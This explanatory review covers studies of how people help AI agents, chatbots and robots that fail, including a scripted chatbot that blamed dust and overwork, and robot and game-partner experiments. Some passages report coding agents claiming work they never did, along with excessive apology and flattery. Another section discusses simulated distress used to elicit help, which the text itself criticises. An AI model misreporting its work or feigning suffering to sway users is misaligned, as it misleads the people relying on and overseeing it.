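# How people help AI agents that make mistakes, and how the agents' error explanations affect that help

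## Kinds of help, kinds of explanation, and how studies measure them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts or answers within a task it shares with a person, such as a chatbot, a program that writes code, a household robot or a computer-controlled partner in a game. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics and psychology study whether people respond to an agent's mistakes by correcting it, supplying what it lacks, comforting it or giving up on it, and whether the work succeeds. They also study the agent's messages after errors, because an apology or an explanation of the cause may change how people respond.

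In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures that users described in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In one post, an agent had reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one still lacked the change: the function existed, but nothing called it. A person in this position could point out the missed file and let the agent finish, or write the missing line by hand. Some would discard all the agent's work and start again, add a standing instruction to check each file before reporting, or stop delegating. A few might tell a chattier agent that everyone slips up sometimes.

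### Kinds of help

Psychologists call an action prosocial when it benefits somebody else. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, divide prosocial behaviour towards agents into two types. Instrumental support is help with the task, such as showing a lost delivery robot the right route or naming an object that a robot cannot recognise. Emotional support is comfort, reassurance or encouragement. One such message in their study read "That's okay, don't worry. We all make mistakes."

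Correction is a form of instrumental support in which the person tells or shows the agent what it got wrong so that the work can be fixed, as in "You missed the fourteenth file." Teaching is meant to improve how the agent handles later tasks. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, one of whom had begun telling the agent not to write any code until the two of them had agreed on the scope, and had limited its time and number of attempts. Among people who had experienced a failure, changing the agent's instructions was the most common lasting remedy, making up 36% of the remedies they described.

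Some kinds of help fit the word "prosocial" better than others. A developer who corrects a coding agent is mostly looking after their own project, and one who deletes the agent's work and redoes it by hand completes the task without helping the agent. Comforting a chatbot is closer to what psychologists usually mean by the word. So people may have different reasons for comforting an agent than for fixing its mistakes.

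### What an agent's message can contain

After an error, an agent may give a cause, apologize, ask for help or report progress. These serve different purposes, but a single message often combines several.

An error explanation is the agent's own statement of what went wrong and why, whether or not it is true. For example, Li and colleagues had a chatbot blame dust and poor cooling for wrong image labels that the researchers had scripted.

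An apology expresses regret but may contain no information about the fault. Mittal and colleagues cite a user whose coding agent, stuck in a loop, "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times". They classify excessive apology and flattery together as a type of failure, and 13 of the 16 survey participants who rated that category had encountered it.

A request for help can omit both an expression of regret and an explanation of what went wrong. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviewed 52 studies of how people handle robot failures. In one of these studies, a robot in difficulty signalled to bystanders with sound and light. People took the sound to mean that the robot needed help and the light to show how urgently. The signal did not indicate what had gone wrong.

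A progress report states what the agent has done and what remains. It is the easiest of the four to overlook because it need not mention an error. If it is false, as with the 15 files, the person has no reason to step in. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit, 679 (about 10%) involved agents reporting actions they had never taken. That share reflects what people complain about on eight technical forums, not how often agents misreport, and it excludes false reports that nobody caught.

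*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 recommendations for designers from 106 earlier papers. One is that an agent should acknowledge its mistake as well as explain what went wrong. Another is shared repair, in which the agent and the user divide the work of recovering from a breakdown and the user can correct the agent's interpretation of the task. The two recommendations have different aims. The first is meant to restore trust, but a person can forgive an agent without knowing how to get it working again.

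### Willingness and knowledge

An agent's message after an error can affect both whether people want to help and whether they know how. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a corridor. If it plays a recording about how distressing this is, passers-by may feel sorry for it but still not know what it needs. If it announces that the door ahead is locked, a passer-by can open the door even without feeling any sympathy. A message that does both would presumably work best, and one that gives the wrong cause could lead a willing helper to fix the wrong thing.

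Honig and Oron-Gilad build this separation into their model of how people process robot failures, which they adapted from a model of how people process warnings. A person must notice the failure, keep attending to it, understand it, fit it to existing beliefs, be motivated to solve it, decide on a remedy and then act. A blockage at any stage can hold up the later ones. Two experiments in their review illustrate different stages. In one, a robot's spoken greeting caught people's attention better than a plain sound, but did not make them more likely to do what the robot asked. In the other, inexperienced users supervised robots while busy with a second task, and a phone app that displayed information about the robots helped them find solutions more than a simple panel of lights and buttons did. The review found research on how robots persuade people, but none on what motivates people to solve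 a robot's failure.

When an agent offers no explanation, people guess at what went wrong. *Helping or watching it happen*, a paper on people who play a turn-taking game with a failing robot, points out that users often have to infer causes and responsibility from the robot's visible behaviour, their expectations and common stories about robots. Software may show no visible behaviour. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, which covered 23 kinds of failure, participants tended to expect the failures they judged more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering).

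### Computers as social actors

Explanations of why people reassure chatbots usually start from the idea that "computers are social actors" (CASA), which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1990s. They held that people automatically apply the social habits they use with one another to machines that show social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises experiments in which people were polite to polite computers, brought gender expectations to computers with gender cues and favoured computers on their own team. People did so even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment.

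*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) provides the best evidence in this tradition for actual helping. A computer first ran what looked like a web search for each of 76 participants and returned either very useful or mediocre results. Participants could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing as many colours as they liked. Those who had received very useful results made an average of 11.0 comparisons when helping the same computer and 5.9 when helping a different, identical one. They also spent longer helping the same computer, 104 seconds against 60. Participants who had received mediocre results made more mistakes when helping the same computer than when helping a different one. This second result matters for agents that make mistakes, because an agent that asks a person for help after a failure has just served that person badly.

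Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the theory's founding experiment on politeness, in which a computer tutors people, praises its own performance and then asks them to rate it. In the original, which had only 10 people per condition, the average rating was 5.6 when people answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another, so they seemed to be polite to the computer that had tutored them. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both cases. Heyselaar interprets this as a sign that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new, but also raises another explanation, that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case the participants may have been polite to both.

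Age may matter too. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those between 43 and 51. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects, but does not show, that the effect will still occur with chatbots, because they are new and give far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. However, the study *One size fits all?* applied a test of social mindfulness to robots and found that people treated them less prosocially than they treat humans, even after the researchers adjusted the setting and materials.

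### How much less people give to agents

CASA predicts that people respond to machines socially, but how strongly they do so compared with how they respond to people is a separate question. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools results across studies. It covers 146 studies in which people dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

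People behaved clearly less generously toward agents than toward humans, with a gap in prosocial behaviour of −0.648 (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.48). If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 74% of people with a human partner would behave more generously than the average person with an agent. People also assigned agents less responsibility for what happened (−0.51). Yet they relied on agents about as much as on humans (−0.02) and performed tasks about equally well with either (0.01). They seem to regard agents as capable partners but feel less obligation to them.

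The prosocial estimate rests on only nine studies and ten effects, although the studies agreed with one another fairly well. It covers behavior such as sharing in dictator games, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and adapting to a partner's perspective in a joint task. Neither is the same as correcting a partner's error. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the studies they pooled were one-off sessions in a laboratory or online, with mainly Western participants. The gap plausibly runs in the same direction for today's agents, but its size could be quite different, particularly for a coding agent whose failures take up a user's afternoon.

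### Intention, behaviour and outcome

In this literature, "people helped the agent" can mean different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. Some measures record stated intention, which is what people say they would do. Li and colleagues measured instrumental support this way, with a single survey item on which participants rated from 1 to 5 their willingness to help the agent, for instance by correcting a wrong label. Other measures record observed behaviour, which is what people do. Li and colleagues measured emotional support by scoring all 976 messages that participants wrote to the chatbot, and Fogg and Nass counted the colour comparisons that participants made.

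People's ratings can differ considerably from their behaviour. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe an experiment in which a robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's trust in it but not their willingness to follow its instructions, even unusual ones. One user in the survey by Mittal and colleagues threw out an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure "slightly serious". Relying on participants' memory is another weakness. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 of 73 described a specific one. How often participants recalled a type of failure was also unrelated to how many reported experiencing it after reading an example.

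Outcome is whether the help worked. Robot researchers record whether users solved the problem, how long each repair took and how often users had to leave their main task to attend to the robot. The joint outcome is how well the person and the agent complete the task together, and it depends heavily on the scoring rule. In the image-labelling task that Li and colleagues used, an image counted as a success only if both partners chose the right label, so a participant who spotted the chatbot's error could not improve the score. People help differently in teams where the stronger partner can overrule the weaker one.

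About half of the robot experiments that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed used a hidden human operator to produce the failures, and only a few examined unplanned ones. Staging the failures this way gives every participant the same error at the same moment, but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

Many of these experiments are between-subjects, meaning that each participant meets one version of the agent and the researchers compare groups. Li and colleagues made eight versions by combining a human or robotic identity, strong or weak emotional language, and emojis or none, and randomly assigned about 30 people to each. Participants who see only one version cannot easily guess what the researchers are comparing. However, ordinary differences between people add noise, so small effects are hard to detect with groups of 30.

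Mediation analysis asks by what route an effect travels. Suppose human-like features make people more helpful, and the researchers suspect that empathy is the link. They estimate two equations:

empathy = constant + a × (human-like features)

help = constant + c × (human-like features) + b × empathy

The product a × b is the part of the effect that runs through empathy, and c is the rest. If a × b is reliably different from zero, researchers say that empathy mediates the effect. Randomly assigning people to agents keeps differences between them from biasing a, but those differences can still bias b. For example, kind people may both feel more empathy and help more, whatever the agent is like. The order of measurement also matters. Li and colleagues measured empathy in a survey after the conversation, when participants had already written the comforting messages that empathy was supposed to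 explain.

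## The image-labelling chatbot that blamed its working conditions

Li and colleagues argue that people are more willing to help a chatbot that has just failed them if it has human-like features, because those features arouse empathy. To test this, they staged a failure, had the chatbot make an excuse, and varied how human it seemed.

### The staged failure

The researchers recruited English speakers aged 21 to 50 through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. They analysed data from 244 people after excluding 23 who failed attention checks. Each participant earned £3 for about 20 minutes. The instructions made clear that the partner was an AI.

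Every participant labelled 20 images with the chatbot. They had to say whether a bus was present in six images, whether the animal was a cat or an owl in eight, and which fruit was shown in the other six. For each image, the chatbot suggested a label, the participant chose one, and the screen then showed the right answer and whether the pair had succeeded. The pair succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot was right about the first 12 images and wrong about the last eight, so every pair failed on those eight. Most adults can tell a cat from an owl, so many participants probably labelled the last images correctly and still saw the pair fail.

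The researchers then told participants that they would next find out why the chatbot had performed badly. In a four-round conversation, the chatbot apologised, explained itself and promised to do better, following a script adapted from earlier work on restoring trust after AI failures. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote a personal greeting and the first reply to each message, so the scripted lines seemed to follow from what the participant had typed.

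The chatbot blamed its errors on poor cooling, dust and long working hours. One line read, "Imagine your workspace being filled with dust, interfering with your tools and equipment." Li and colleagues chose these causes because they do make computers fail and because they resemble bad working conditions for people, so participants could relate to them. They are an odd explanation for this failure, because dust and heat can slow or crash a computer but would not normally make it call an owl a cat. The chatbot finished by promising to do its best in "our future tasks", but only a survey followed.

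### Eight versions of the chatbot

The versions differed in the chatbot's identity, emotional language and use of emojis. The chatbot was either "Jamie", with a cartoon outline of the back of a head, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. In the emotional versions it expressed sorrow, sadness, self-blame and helplessness, while in the plain ones it stated the causes of its errors as facts.

The eight versions cover every combination of features, so every participant counts towards all three comparisons. For emotional language, for example, the researchers could compare 123 people who met an emotional chatbot with 121 who met a plain one. Questions about combinations of features rely on groups of about 30.

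To check that the features worked, the researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the chatbot had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and the ability to experience emotions. Emotional language raised the average rating from 2.70 to 4.14. The human identity raised it from 3.21 to 3.64, and emojis had a similar effect.

### Willingness to help

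Emotional language raised the average survey rating of willingness to help from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5, an increase of about a third of the typical spread of answers within a group. It accounted for 1.6% of all the variation in answers (eta squared = 0.016). The human identity (eta squared = 0.007) and emojis (eta squared = 0.002) had no statistically significant direct effect.

This is fairly weak evidence. The p-value for emotional language was 0.037, meaning that if emotional language had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. But the researchers tested three features on this question, which makes it more likely that at least one would seem to have an effect by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and 0.037 would miss the stricter threshold of 0.017.

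Participants' existing attitudes toward AI accounted for 7.7% of the variation in willingness, nearly five times as much as emotional language. The researchers measured these attitudes at the start, with statements such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting". Designers can't change the opinions users already hold by rewording an agent's apology.

In the table of averages for the eight groups, the last two columns show emotional support, first as a logarithm and then converted back to a 9-point scale.

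| Identity | Language | Emojis | Willingness to help (1–5) | Emotional support (logarithm) | Emotional support (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Bot-002 | Plain | No | 3.70 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| AI-Bot-002 | Plain | Yes | 3.83 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| AI-Bot-002 | Emotional | No | 3.84 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| AI-Bot-002 | Emotional | Yes | 3.90 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Jamie | Plain | No | 3.68 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Jamie | Plain | Yes | 3.83 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
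| Jamie | Emotional | No | 4.45 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Jamie | Emotional | Yes | 4.27 | 0.64 | 4.4 |

Emotional language raised willingness by about 0.6 points when it came from Jamie, but by only about 0.1 when it came from AI-Bot-002. Perhaps people find distress more affecting, or less absurd, from something with a human name. The combined effect of name and emotional language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), so a larger study would have to confirm it.

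Even the plainest chatbot scored 3.70 for people's willingness to help it, well above the midpoint of 3. Most of the willingness that Li and colleagues measured therefore did not depend on human-like features.

### Comforting messages

Two raters scored the 976 messages for emotional support, from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 went to messages that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, such as "That's not true!" Scores of 4 to 6 went to messages that acknowledged the feelings slightly and offered limited sympathy or hope. Scores of 7 to 9 went to messages that explicitly recognized the feelings and offered real support or a possible solution. The raters first scored the same 120 messages separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.84), then split the rest.

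Each participant's score was the average score of their four messages. The spread of these averages differed too much between groups for the planned analysis, so the researchers took base-10 logarithms, which bring high values closer to the rest. For example, messages scoring 1, 2, 5 and 4 have an average of 3, and its logarithm is 0.48.

Raising 10 to the power of a group's figure converts it back to the 9-point scale. For the plain AI-Bot-002 without emojis, 0.24 becomes about 1.7, and for the emotional Jamie with emojis, 0.64 becomes about 4.4. A typical participant offered the first chatbot no comfort at all, while the typical message to the second was something like a mild "don't worry". The other six groups lie between 2.3 and 3.2, in or just above the lowest band, and no group came near the top band. Converted figures run a little lower than ordinary averages, so the real averages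 were somewhat higher.

All three features raised emotional support. Emojis had the largest effect (eta squared 0.071), followed by emotional language (0.048) and the human identity (0.024). But emojis had no detectable effect on willingness to help with the task, which suggests that the two kinds of help respond to different things.

Some of the effect of emotional language may come from the scoring. Raters judged whether a message acknowledged the chatbot's feelings, and a chatbot that states facts about its cooling system expresses few feelings to acknowledge, so a polite, practical reply could easily score low.

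Li and colleagues also propose a tipping point, beyond which human-like features have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The statistical test for this was marginal (p = 0.056), and the group averages don't support it very well. The plainest chatbot averaged 0.24 on the logarithm of the score. Human identity alone added 0.14, emotional language alone 0.13 and emojis alone 0.16. These add up to 0.67, slightly more than the 0.64 observed when the chatbot had all three. Adding the effects on the original 9-point scale instead gives 3.8, less than the observed 4.4, so the extra effect appears only on that scale.

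### Empathy as the route to helping

Li and colleagues measured both cognitive empathy (understanding another's situation) and affective empathy (sharing or responding to another's feelings). For affective empathy, participants rated from 1 to 7 how sympathetic, softhearted, warm, compassionate, tender and moved they had felt. Emotional language raised the average from 3.26 to 4.77, the largest effect on help or empathy in the experiment (eta squared 0.154). It also raised cognitive empathy, from 2.96 to 3.58 on a 5-point scale. The human identity raised both kinds by smaller amounts, and emojis raised neither reliably.

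The researchers then estimated how much of each feature's effect ran through each kind of empathy. For the effect of emotional language on willingness to help, they attributed 0.26 points to affective empathy, 0.13 to cognitive empathy, and −0.06 to a direct effect. These add up to 0.33, close to the raw difference of 0.35. Li and colleagues call this full mediation because the direct effect was not distinguishable from zero. However, its confidence interval runs from −0.32 to 0.21, so a direct effect more than half the size of the total is still possible.

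The human identity raised willingness to help by 0.12 points through affective empathy alone, though its overall effect was not significant. Emojis increased comforting messages, but not through either kind of empathy. Li and colleagues suggest that people respond to emojis automatically, then think more deliberately when a survey asks whether they would help. A simpler explanation may be that emojis make a chat feel informal, and people write back in the same friendly tone.

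One of the three statements on the cognitive-empathy scale was "I believe the agent's unsatisfactory performance came from the poor working conditions." Participants could agree because they had taken the chatbot's point of view or just because they believed its explanation. Some of the measured cognitive empathy may therefore be belief in a false excuse, and emotional language may have worked partly by making the excuse more convincing.

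Another weakness is that the survey came after the messages, so people who had written kind ones may have looked back and decided that they must have felt compassionate. A stronger test would manipulate empathy directly, assigning some participants to imagine the chatbot's situation and others to stay detached. *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* reports that having people watch robots from two different viewpoints, to shift their perspective, did not change how they behaved towards another participant. This is discouraging for the idea that perspective-taking makes people more helpful, but the study measured behavior towards a human, so it doesn't settle whether taking an agent's perspective makes people help the agent.

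### What participants said

After the conversation, Li and colleagues asked participants why they had or hadn't comforted the chatbot, and why they would or wouldn't help it. Of the 244 participants, 28 gave empathy as their reason for being willing to help, and all of them had talked to a chatbot with at least one human-like feature. One of them, who had talked to Jamie, reported feeling "annoyance toward whoever was not cleaning the workspace", although the workspace didn't exist.

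Participants did not always need to believe that the chatbot had feelings to comfort it. One whose chatbot used emojis with plain language wrote "I know it can't really feel emotions" but still wanted to make it feel better. Another in that group wrote that "it seems cruel not to comfort it". Nine of the 30 people who used the chatbot with all three features wrote that it had felt like a real human being, a reason nobody in the other groups gave.

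People who refused mostly pointed out that the chatbot was a program. "It's not alive, it doesn't need to be comforted," wrote one who had used the plainest version. Some people who used emotional versions also refused. Li and colleagues suggest that a short work task may have led people to see the chatbot as a tool, and that users of companion chatbots might be more willing to offer comfort.

The paper's conclusion mentions two further motives, wanting the joint work to succeed and being a generally helpful person, but the reported themes include neither. That is a pity, because wanting the work to succeed is probably the most common reason people correct agents outside a laboratory.

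### What the experiment cannot show

The chatbot gave every participant the same apology, excuse and promise. Because no group met a chatbot that failed without explaining itself, the experiment cannot show how the explanation affected people's helpfulness, if at all. It shows how the delivery of an explanation matters when the content stays the same. Other experiments have varied the apology itself.

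Participants who said they would help with the task never had the chance to. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that later studies record whether people actually correct an agent's errors or give it feedback. They add that participants may have had less opportunity to help when the chatbot blamed its hardware, since a person in an online chat can't clean a computer.

This left participants who wanted to help with nothing useful to do. The paper's example of a top-scoring message begins "There must be someone or a unit responsible for handling issues" and goes on to encourage the chatbot. The advice is kind and sensible, but it addresses a problem that did not exist. If the chatbot had been a real system that mislabelled owls, the message would have led its maintainers to check the fans instead of the labelling.

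Help could not have improved the results either. The scoring rule capped every pair at 12 out of 20, and the conversation was not followed by a second round of labelling in which correction or encouragement might have helped. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about joint outcomes.

The study also consisted of a single short session, in which participants lost only a score in a game and saw one run of errors followed by one apology. The chatbot's distress might move people less the fifth time they heard it, particularly if the labels were still wrong.

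### The objection to simulated distress

Based on their findings, Li and colleagues suggest that designers give an agent that needs help a human name and picture, and have it sound nervous or sorry when it makes mistakes. They recommend keeping emotional expression low during the work, to avoid encouraging too much trust, and using more of it afterwards, when the agent needs help or feedback. They also suggest that a companion chatbot could express sadness so that its users have the satisfaction of comforting it.

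The paper warns that people may rely too much on very human-like chatbots, form emotional bonds with them and reveal too much about themselves. It does not consider whether it is acceptable to get people to help by having a chatbot express suffering that, as far as anyone knows, it does not feel.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, give the most developed argument that it usually isn't. They hold that an artificial entity's design should elicit emotional reactions that fit its real capacities and moral status, meaning how much it matters for its own sake. They call it overshooting when people respond to something as if it had more of either than it does, for example when a sophisticated tool with a cute interface elicits deep empathy. They worry that overshooting leads people to spend care, time and money on things without needs instead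 of on people and animals that have them. Getting someone to correct a label is a very small case of this, but the method Li and colleagues recommend works the same way, and a company could use it on millions of people.

A disclaimer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a non-sentient system with an expressive face and voice, labelled as not sentient. A user might believe the label and still feel that the system is sentient. Similarly, the instructions told Li and colleagues' participants that they were talking to an AI, and some comforted it while knowing, as one put it, that it couldn't feel.

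Emotional language raised people's stated willingness to help by about a third of a standard deviation. In the check on the chatbot's features, it raised their belief that the chatbot had a mind, consciousness and emotions by about 1.1 standard deviations, taking the average participant from disagreeing to roughly neutral. On these figures, a designer who followed the advice would make people say they were a little more willing to help, but would mislead them much more about what the agent is. That mistaken impression could also affect how people treat the agent. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people gave more moral consideration to robots described as able to feel, and were less likely to sacrifice them in moral dilemmas.

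Suleyman (2025), writing as the head of Microsoft AI, takes a stricter line in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, arguing that AI systems should not claim feelings such as shame or guilt and "must not trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer. The emotional chatbot in the experiment, which blamed itself and expressed helplessness, is close to what Suleyman wants companies to avoid. Suleyman's reasons are partly political. If enough people believe that AI systems suffer, Suleyman expects them to campaign for AI rights, which Suleyman considers a dangerous distraction from the welfare of humans and animals.

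This argument assumes that AI systems are not conscious, and not everyone is sure of that. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave the question open, and their policy also covers systems that can suffer. If a system could suffer, a bland design would be a mistake because people would neglect it. They imagine a being with human-like interests that can plead for its life only through a prompt warning that deletion will cancel its tasks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the policy is hard to apply, because nobody can match emotional reactions to a system's moral standing without being able to judge that standing with some confidence. While that standing is uncertain, the paper advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience from human-like behaviour.

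The uncertainty hardly matters for the chatbot in this experiment, though, because the researchers wrote its complaints. Even if GPT-4 had feelings of some kind, a script about dust in a workspace would not be a report of them. One can therefore object to simulated distress on grounds of honesty alone.

There are reasonable arguments on the other side. Li and colleagues also suggest using emotional chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept strong feelings towards fictions and role-play so long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards. They also take seriously the charge that their policy is paternalistic, and suggest that the law might let companies sell emotionally misleading systems to adults if they are clearly labelled. A plain "sorry about that" from a chatbot is arguably a courtesy and not a claim to feel anything. The objection is strongest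 when a person is trying to work, has not agreed to any pretence, and helps because they believe or half-believe a story of suffering.

Agents can also ask for help without explaining their errors. Li and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot use phrases such as "I could use your input here", which would be just as honest from AI-Bot-002. They propose that later studies have the chatbot blame something like the quality of its training data. If that were the real cause, a participant could help fix it, for instance by labelling a few more images of owls.

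## Robots and game partners helped unasked, and robots that ask

The chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment talked at length about a problem that nobody could fix. By contrast, a robot across a table from a person can say nothing about a failure that the person could correct with one hand.

### A silent robot that dropped its pieces

In *Helping or watching it happen*, 17 people aged 20 to 34 each played eight games of Tic-Tac-Toe against Epi, a humanoid research robot. Players claimed squares by placing coloured balls on a grid on the table. Participants learned only afterwards that an operator chose Epi's moves from a set of recorded movements. A second researcher sat behind a curtain and pushed out each ball for Epi to pick up.

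Epi's hands have no sensors, so when it missed a ball, it still finished the movement, moving its empty hand to the grid and opening it over the chosen square. Sometimes it gripped a ball loosely and dropped it on the way. It also froze during some moves because the researchers had programmed in pauses of 4 or 10 seconds for an earlier study of delays. The misses and drops were accidents, like almost all the incidents in the analysis. This is unusual, because most studies in the field stage failures deliberately.

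The researchers filmed the games from the side and the front and selected 26 clips of 15 to 30 seconds. They transcribed the clips, lining up each glance, gesture and word with the robot's movements. They also wrote "thick descriptions", which add mood, posture and social setting to the sequence of events. They did not interview anyone, so their account of what participants felt is their interpretation of the video.

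In one clip, Epi lost its ball, moved its empty hand to the grid and then came to rest with its hand on top of the ball. The participant reached towards it, stopped with his hand in the air and said "uhmm". A few seconds later he told the researcher, "i think he missed the ball. Can I–?" The researcher laughed and said that he could, and within three seconds he had pulled the ball from under Epi's hand and put it on the right square. He seems to have known from the start what was wrong and how to fix it, but he was waiting for permission.

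Another participant began to reach for a ball that Epi had missed, but stopped when the researcher's hand came out from behind the curtain to adjust it. When Epi missed again, she stayed still for almost six seconds, then asked, "should I help him?" She was looking at the robot but talking to the researcher.

A third participant left the mistake unfixed and played as though Epi's move had counted. After Epi opened its empty hand over a square, she waited briefly and put her own ball where it would block the line that Epi's missing ball would have helped to complete.

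### Four kinds of help

The clips show physical repair, interpretation, emotional care and monitoring. Physical repair included fetching lost balls, straightening ones that Epi had nudged off the grid and, in one case, rolling a dropped ball under Epi's moving hand so that the robot still seemed to be making the move. Some participants kept tidying up after the game was decided, so they can't have been doing it to win.

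The woman who blocked the imaginary line worked out what Epi had been trying to do and acted on that intention. Whether this counts as help is debatable, since the ball stayed where it was, but it kept the game going and prevented her from gaining an unfair advantage.

Participants showed emotional care mostly through facial expressions. One looked sad when Epi failed to pick up a ball, and another laughed awkwardly. The researchers wonder whether these reactions were meant for the robot or for the person controlling it. Earlier video research supports the second possibility. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad, people smiled, nodded and shook their heads less at a failing robot when they could not see an experimenter.

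Monitoring means staying alert and ready to step in. While Epi struggled, one participant sat very still with a tense jaw, and his eyebrows rose and fell at critical moments. He never touched anything, so a bystander would probably have said that he only watched.

Epi gave no spoken explanation in any of these cases and did not signal with its eyes. People could tell that it needed help because they could see the ball on the table and the empty hand. The square under the open hand, together with the game's rules, showed them where the ball should have gone. The programmed pauses were harder to interpret, since a hand hovering over the grid could mean that Epi was thinking. That explanation became less plausible if Epi dropped the ball while hovering.

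### Why some people held back

Participants often hesitated or gave up partway, and the researchers suggest several reasons. Most were reluctant to reach into the robot's side of the table, particularly if that meant touching its hand. One leaned forward and back repeatedly before stretching out her fingers and tugging the ball free without touching Epi. She may have disliked being so close to the robot or feared breaking it. Epi also twitches at the start of each movement, which made it hard to know when its turn was over.

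The researcher's presence also affected whether people helped. Once people had seen a hand emerge to fix a problem, they had reason to think repairs were somebody else's job. Others seemed unsure whether helping would spoil the experiment. When the researcher or Epi tried again, participants usually drew back but stayed ready to act on the next turn.

Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, summarise the study as showing that people actively support robots with physical repairs, emotional care and interpretation. That is a fair account of the clips, but the researchers chose the clips for being interesting and do not report how many participants helped and how many only watched. The laboratory probably also encouraged helping, since participants could not easily walk away from the robot as they might in a shop or a corridor.

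### Noticing that an AI player is stuck

Everyone in the Epi study was looking at the same small grid, but people who are busy with their own work may not notice that an agent needs help. *Prosocial Acts Towards AI Shaped By Reciprocation And Awareness* (Hu, Akash and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an online game in which a person and an AI player moved around a grid of rooms and collected separate sets of tokens. Either player could get stuck in a room whose doors had changed to the other player's colour, and only the other player could let them out.

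Each participant played five 90-second rounds. The AI got stuck in three of them and the person in two, in an order that varied between groups. Whenever the person got stuck, the AI set off to free them after five seconds. Freeing a partner earned no points, and the instructions did not specify whether the game was cooperative or competitive. The AI got stuck because of the game's design, not because it made a mistake, so participants had no reason to be annoyed with it.

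The 177 participants in the first experiment freed the AI in 45% of the cases where they could have. The most common reason people gave for not helping was that they had not noticed the AI was stuck (35%). Others said they were competing with it (24%) or were busy with their own tokens.

Hu and colleagues' second experiment, with 164 new participants, differed only in that the room flashed for one second when either player had been stuck for three seconds. People now freed the AI in 54% of cases, and only 10% of the reasons for not helping were about failing to notice. They also stopped their own collecting sooner to help.

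The increase of nine percentage points is worthwhile for a one-second flash, but people still left the AI stuck nearly half the time. Of the participants in the second experiment who explained why they had not helped, 13 mentioned competition and eight said they did not know how to help. A flash attracts attention but does not show people that they need to walk into the room. The increase also comes from comparing two separate experiments without random assignment between them, so differences between their participants could account for some of it.

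Receiving help from the AI affected people's behaviour more than the flash did. In the first experiment, 22% of people freed the AI at their first opportunity if it had not yet freed them, 35% if it had freed them once and 53% if it had freed them twice. With flashing, the figures were 31%, 41% and 68%. Returning a favour was also the most common reason people gave for helping, at 41% and then 52%, while 10% and then 4% cited feelings for the AI. Fogg and Nass similarly found in the 1990s that people worked harder for a computer that had served them well.

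Gratitude may not be the whole explanation. The tutorial did not mention that players could get stuck, so people whom the AI had already rescued not only had a favour to return but had also learned what being stuck looked like and how to end it. An experiment that taught people this through a neutral demonstration would separate gratitude from knowledge.

People can also help an agent without thinking of it as help. Candon, Hsu and colleagues, in *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance*, had 186 people play the arcade game Space Invaders beside a computer-controlled spaceship. In one round the ship came over early to shoot some of the participant's enemies, which earned points for the participant and none for itself. Afterwards, 129 people (69%) shot at least one enemy that earned points for the ship, which none of them had done before it came over. Only 83 of the 129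 said they had helped it.

Of those 83 people, 25 said they had finished their own side of the screen, and 12 said they were returning the favour. It made no reliable difference whether the researchers had introduced the partner as a human, a computer or an AI. The experiment didn't include a partner that never helped, so it can't show how many people would have crossed the screen anyway once they had nothing left to shoot.

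### Asking for help and merely disclosing a problem

Some of Epi's opponents held back because they were unsure whether help was wanted. An agent can remove that doubt by asking for help, or it can only state its problem. Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *Can You Help Me?*, a study of 100 children aged 6 to 10 who played a treasure-hunting game on a tablet with a small robot called Misty. The child and the robot took turns picking squares from separate grids, so neither could win at the other's expense.

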